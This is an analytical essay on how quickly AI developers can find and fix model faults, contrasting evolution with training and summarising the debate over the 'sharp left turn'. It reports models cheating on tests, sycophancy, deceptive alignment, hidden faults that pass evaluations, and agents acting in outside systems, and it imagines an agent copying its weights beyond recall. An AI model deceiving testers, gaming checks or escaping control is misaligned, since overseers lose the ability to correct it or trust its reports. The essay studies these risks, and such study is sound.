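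Suppose a new variant gives an advantage of 1% per generation (s = 0.01) in a population of N = 10,000 people. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so the variant starts as one copy among 20,000, and the odds against it are 19,999 to 1. Selection shifts these odds by about 1% per generation. The variant has practically taken over once the odds are 19,999 to 1 in its favor, so they have to change by a factor of about (2N)²:

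time to spread ≈ ln((2N)²) ÷ s = (2 ÷ s) × ln(2N) ≈ 200 × 9.9 ≈ 2,000 generations

At 25 years per generation, that is about 50,000 years. Roberts and Josephs (2026), in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*, give a formula of this type and note that the result depends mainly on the size of the advantage. A population 100 times larger would need only about 2,900 generations. Another population genetics paper, *Sweeps in time*, uses a slightly different approximation that gives about 1,060 generations, or 26,500 years, for the original example.

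Most good variants never spread through the population, because the first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* puts the chance that a single copy takes over at about 1 − e^(−2s), which is 2% here. The same improvement would therefore have to arise about 50 times, on average, before it lasted. If software patches spread this way, about 49 of every 50 correct ones would be lost by chance, and the other would take 50,000 years to install.

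This comparison somewhat understates how fast natural selection works, since many variants can spread at once and their carriers benefit long before the variants take over. Evolution can also be fast in calendar time. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 2,000 generations in four weeks, less time than Anthropic needed to find the causes of Claude's problems in the summer of 2025.

Developers' greater advantage over natural selection is that they can look for causes. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to one reward signal and removed that signal. Natural selection could only have favored models that happened to mention goblins less, keeping whatever other traits those models had.

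Developers don't always use this advantage, and sometimes choose models in a way that is much closer to natural selection. When OpenAI chose the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it relied on an A/B test that showed which version users preferred, but not why.

### Pope's argument against the comparison

The evolution analogy is central to what Nate Soares, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the "sharp left turn". Soares expects that some AI will become able to master fields far beyond its training, but that its good behavior will not carry over. His main example is humanity. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but humans went from stone tools to Moon landings without making it their goal to leave as many descendants as possible.

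*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that humanity's sudden progress had a cause that AI development lacks. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time evolution takes to make one. Other animals lose the results when they die, but humans pass some on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns is passed on, culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do.

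On this account, human progress took off because culture ended an enormous waste of learning. AI developers have no comparable waste to end, because they put most of their computing into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones, deleting what each has learned and slightly adjusting the design.

To repeat evolution's failure, Pope says, a developer would have to deliberately build a learning process whose goal didn't include what people want, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the process overseeing it, and then let it run without intervening. A developer can stop a training run and change the reward signal, whereas evolution never intervened when a person was learning habits that would leave them with fewer descendants.

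Pope thinks AI progress could accelerate, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather their own training data, but he expects both to still allow experiments. He compared eight techniques for making models behave well with eleven recent technical advances, and expected no advance to seriously disrupt any technique. The main exception was methods for reading a model's internal workings, which may need rebuilding when the model's architecture changes.

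Pope recommended testing this prediction, and later evidence is mixed. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made models more capable, but it also increased cheating in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. However, Anthropic substantially reduced cheating between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, so its methods still had some effect despite this problem.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a discussion of the essay that the analogy might work better one level up. Companies run many training processes, some with little supervision. The research community then acts as the outer optimizer, the slower process that selects among them, because other companies copy and investors fund whatever does best on benchmarks.

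Pope replied that no company is likely to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than any before it, so the community has no hidden reserve like the one that culture released. Pope also argued that nobody should want an AI to share the community's "goal", since that would mean an AI devoted to impressing developers or scoring well on benchmarks.

Byrnes answered that a better algorithm could produce a very different model without a huge increase in computing power. Pope agreed that sudden jumps could have other causes, since he had argued only that evolution is not evidence for such jumps. Pope's second reply also leaves a practical problem unsolved, because a company under pressure to score well may train such an AI without wanting to.

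### The critics' answers

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that the human case is at least some evidence. He argues that if people had advanced gradually over millions of years and had cared mainly about leaving descendants, that would have been reassuring, so what actually happened should be at least somewhat worrying.

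Pope's reply to Mowshowitz uses probabilities to assess whether humanity's sharp left turn is evidence that powerful learning systems generally tend to make such turns. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that this general tendency exists. If humanity's turn was certain given the tendency and only 10% likely without it, observing the turn raises that probability to 91%. But if evolution's wastefulness made the turn certain in either case, as Pope believes, the probability stays at 50%. How much the probability should change therefore depends on how well culture explains humanity's turn.

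Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks nobody understands this well enough. Other animals also pass things on to their young. Some learn by imitation, and beavers inherit dams. If a channel between generations were enough, more species should have advanced as quickly as humans did. Pope replied that those channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation about the same head start, whereas human culture keeps growing. This answers Kulveit's examples well but doesn't explain why human culture began to grow. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) points out that researchers still disagree about whether the decisive change was language, better imitation or new social structures.

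Two of Mowshowitz's other objections apply more directly to repairing AI models. The first is that an overseer loses control once it is too weak to correct the process it oversees, even if it is nowhere near a billion times weaker. The second is that reproduction did limit some cultures when culture changed slowly. Monastic groups, for example, had few children and stayed small. This check became less effective as culture sped up. A monitoring system that suits today's pace of AI development could likewise fail if the pace increased.

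Mowshowitz also doubts that experiments on current models can show what will work later. Relying on them assumes that future models will have similar faults and respond to similar repairs. That is sometimes true, as when OpenAI recognised the goblins at once in GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's safety tests for short tasks missed faults that appeared when a later model worked for much longer.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a fictional alternative. A designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives such as hunger and a taste for sugar, tests them in Africa, and leaves. She returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the appetite she designed. The drives still work as she built them, but people have invented options that didn't exist during her tests.

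Ev could have changed a great deal by checking in more often. Byrnes therefore distinguishes testing an AI before release from supervising it afterwards. He doubts that tests alone can give people much confidence in an AI that keeps learning and inventing things. He thinks close supervision would help much more, but he is mostly pessimistic that people will manage it once AIs make discoveries on their own.

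Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not yet generate ideas, judge them and build on the results to any significant degree. AI has since advanced enough for OpenAI's long-running model to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Developers still retrain, monitor and withdraw these models, so they are not permanently in Ev's position. But an agent that works alone for a week leaves them in that position for longer than a chatbot that answers one question.

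### How much slack a developer allows

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room a learning process has to develop before the process overseeing it corrects it. Slack can be a gap in time, in information, or in the causal connection between a correction and what it is meant to change.

The faults of 2025 and 2026 include gaps in time, information and causal connection, so a developer that measures only time would miss the other two. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to recognise that its agents were active in outside systems. It also lacked information, because thumbs-up clicks showed that people liked an answer but not whether the answer had helped them. The causal connection was weak at Google, where an accidental penalty changed what a model wrote about shortcuts more than whether it took them.

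The essay suggests measuring slack by counting the unsupervised steps a model takes between rewards, though researchers haven't agreed on a way to measure it. A model that gets a human rating after every answer has little slack, while one that can choose its own training data has a lot.

One reader of the essay doubted that measuring slack would settle the argument. Pope would probably change his mind if AI training turned out to have a lot of it. But a small amount would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also doubt that people can and will use their chances to intervene. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this doubt, since OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

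### The delays beside the release interval

The repair loop is better compared with the release interval, the time between one model generation and the next, than with evolution, which is little help in judging whether the loop is fast enough. In this table, the interval starts with the release that introduced the fault.

| Fault | Discovery delay | Diagnosis delay | Time until the next generation |
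|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating | None | None | 3 months |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | 3 days | 5 days, to a suspected cause | 3½ months |
| GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users | About 10 months | Unclear | 15 months |
| GPT-5.1's goblins | Less than a month | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Less than a day | 3 to 4 days | Not in the weights |
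| Claude's server bugs, 2025 | 24 days or more | 14 days or less | Not in the weights |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness, 2026 | About a week | More than a week | Not in the weights |

If discovering and diagnosing a fault takes longer than the time until the next generation, the developer trains the new model without knowing the cause, and that model is likely to have the fault too. This applies to faults that come from training data or reward signals, but not to server bugs, which don't enter the next model's weights however long they last.

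In practice the deadline is earlier, because training takes time. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days, starts training each one 40 days before its release, and needs 150 days to discover a fault and find its cause. It starts training the next three models 20, 80 and 140 days after releasing the faulty one, so all three are likely to have the same fault. The fourth starts training on day 200, so it can avoid the fault, and users get it on day 240.

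If the company released a model every 30 days instead, six successors would have the fault, but the corrected model would arrive on day 210. Faster releases can spread a fault to more generations and still end it sooner. The earlier repair matters more to users, but the number of generations is the bigger concern if each one makes the fault worse, for example because the developer trains each model on the previous one's answers.

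The goblin habit clearly failed the condition, and it also appeared in GPT-5.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating easily met the condition, and Claude 4 cheated much less. GPT-4o's flattering update also met it, at eight days compared with three and a half months. However, outside researchers found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic. OpenAI had explained only the sudden increase in flattery.

The case of vulnerable users is the most worrying of the four. If the fault began with GPT-4o's release, OpenAI received the first warnings about five months before it released GPT-5, but GPT-5 still did badly on OpenAI's difficult mental health test. An early enough warning doesn't help much if the developer has no test for the fault or doesn't treat it as urgent.

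AI could shorten both the delays in correcting faults and the interval between releases. Mowshowitz cites Jan Leike's plan for OpenAI's Superalignment project, which was to have AI systems do alignment research so that it could keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Mowshowitz also points out that AI researchers working in parallel at machine speed could make AI development many times faster. If AI cut the 150-day delay to 50 days and the release interval from 60 days to 20, with training time shrinking in proportion, three successors would still have the fault. Users would get repairs sooner, but the developer would be no better at keeping faults out of its next models.

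### Faults that trial and error may not reach

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. People try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this also works for AI, and so wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers' problems remain. Wentworth argues that training on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards a model for mistakes that people overlook as well as for good answers. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or dishonest. Google's accidental penalty is a similar real case.

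Other problems develop too slowly for short tests to catch. Lead made petrol engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test could not have shown how breathing the fumes for decades would affect people. GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users was much smaller and developed faster, but it also built up over long conversations that most tests didn't cover.

Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works and millions of people build one, but nobody asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

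An AI could warn about such dangers, but people might not be able to check the warning. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the enemy is performing a ritual that lets them see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder could kill him. Hiring an expert wouldn't help unless he knew which expert to trust.

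OpenAI's experience is somewhat encouraging, because its automated audit found calculator hacking even though it had no category for it. But people could understand calculator hacking as soon as they saw it. The lord's problem is harder, because he can see everything the enemy does and still not understand the danger.

Wentworth also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and count how often they work. But they can't use trial and error to learn how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement distinguishes good advice from successful persuasion. A chatbot company has the same problem when it wants to help users but can most easily measure whether they come back.

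We can't tell from the known incidents how common such problems are, because the table includes only faults that somebody eventually noticed. It would look much the same whether developers had missed a few others or thousands.

### When a repair fixes some faults and hides others

One critic replied that Wentworth had wrongly treated the loop as either working or failing. The critic argued that training on human ratings removes some faults and hides others, and that it could make a dangerous model safe enough even if it would be inadequate for a more difficult one.

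Suppose a model has 100 visible faults, each doing one unit of harm before the developer deals with it. A round of training removes 60, hides 30 and leaves ten unchanged. If a hidden fault does twice as much harm because it lasts longer, total harm falls from 100 to 70. If it does ten times as much, total harm rises to 310. Training reduces total harm here as long as a hidden fault does less than three times the harm of a visible one. It may therefore reduce the harm from verbal tics but increase the harm from deception.

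Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, since customers complain and engineers want working products. He thinks extra research on human ratings would make the difference only if commercial effort fell just short of what safety required, which he considers unlikely. He also puts the probability that trial and error will fail for AI close to one. The critic pointed out that finding failures earlier could give researchers time to develop better methods, even if ratings alone were not enough. Claude 4 fits this view because early evidence of cheating helped Anthropic improve its training tasks, reward signals and tests.

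Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, is less certain than Wentworth that the method will fail. Harms imagines a fairly powerful AI trained to accept correction, with researchers examining its internal activity and security experts trying to break its containment. Its developers try to improve it step by step. Harms considers the project reckless but not certain to fail, and gives rough odds for three dangers:

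| Danger | Chance that it ruins the project | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump in ability | 25% | 75% |
| Deception or hidden problems | 50% | 50% |
| Confusion about the goal or how to measure it | 70% | 30% |

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each danger gives about an 11% chance of success, assuming the dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30%, because a project that avoids the largest danger would probably avoid the others too. Harms offers these figures as intuitions, so they mainly illustrate how several moderate risks can combine into a large one.

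Wentworth replies that a developer can reward an AI for reporting that it has searched its own thoughts for bad plans, but the reward depends only on the report. Faking a search may be easier than doing one. Harms compares the problem to teaching algebra. A student might pass one test by cheating or memorizing a few tricks, but passing many different tests is good evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring.

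The 2025 incidents include an example for each side. OpenAI's A/B test seemed to measure quality but partly measured flattery, as Wentworth would expect. But Anthropic's several measures of cheating all showed less of it with Claude 4, though by different amounts, and together they are better evidence of improvement than any one of them alone.

### What repeated testing selects for

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models that repeatedly take an alignment test. Each model has a set of beliefs, each with one score for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

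The starting share of deceptive beliefs depends on the correlation between the two scores, written ρ:

deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

With a useless test (ρ = 0), a quarter of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, and the average share rose to 34.7% after repeated selection. With a good test (ρ = 0.8), about a tenth were deceptive at the start. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), no belief can look good and do harm, so the share stayed at zero. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the population settle faster but had little effect on the final share. A company that became stricter about test scores without improving the test would mostly reach the same result sooner.

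Eicher then tried several remedies. Making the test better at detecting harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly reduced the real good the models did. Doing both and also introducing random changes into the models worked best. It reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased the real good without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

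Eicher cites 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "deceptive alignment", in which a model has its own goal and behaves well because that helps it get through training. The simulation shows that a population of models can come to look better than it is even if no model plans anything, because the test selects for models that look good.

However, the simulated developers can only select models by their scores. They can't read a transcript, trace a fault to a reward signal and remove it. The simulation therefore represents a company that picks the winner of an A/B test better than one that diagnoses its models' faults. It also treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, so its percentages can't be applied to real models.

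### Does one failure have to be final?

According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. If they are right, fixing AI misbehavior quickly can't help with the failure that matters most, because nobody would survive to fix it.

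Yudkowsky also thinks that feedback corrects a model's abilities better than its goals. In a passage Byrnes quotes, he argues that a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct. But a wrong goal can produce the right behavior in every training example. For instance, a coding agent whose goal is to pass tests will behave like one whose goal is to write working software, as long as the tests are good. Training doesn't favor either goal in that case, and the two agents may act very differently when a test is broken.

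Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, expect the opposite, because people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to create a deadly plague can still object to one, and an AI could learn that objection before anyone was able to create the plague. Experiments with Claude suggest that both outcomes are possible. Training on scenarios close to a blackmail test improved behavior mainly in similar tests, while training on thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas also improved it in less similar ones.

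Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often treats these two claims as one. A pilot may have only one chance to land a plane after both engines fail, but can practice the landing many times in a simulator.

Researchers can test detection methods by deliberately giving a model a fault, as Anthropic did when it trained a model to pursue rewards by almost any means. These tests help only if the laboratory faults are enough like real ones. A method that detects a deliberate fault might still fail on one that arises by accident in a more capable model. Christiano also sees a problem with incentives, because nothing forces a company to solve the problems it finds in the laboratory before it builds the next system. He considers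 this a bigger obstacle than the science.

Others doubt there will be a single critical try. Control could weaken gradually over many releases, which would give developers more chances to intervene but might make it less obvious when they should.

A failure that nobody can undo must be stopped before it becomes permanent, which could be long before the next release. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 kept running for about two and a half hours, but it only sent questions to an outside chatbot. If it had used that time to copy a model's weights to computers around the world, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies.
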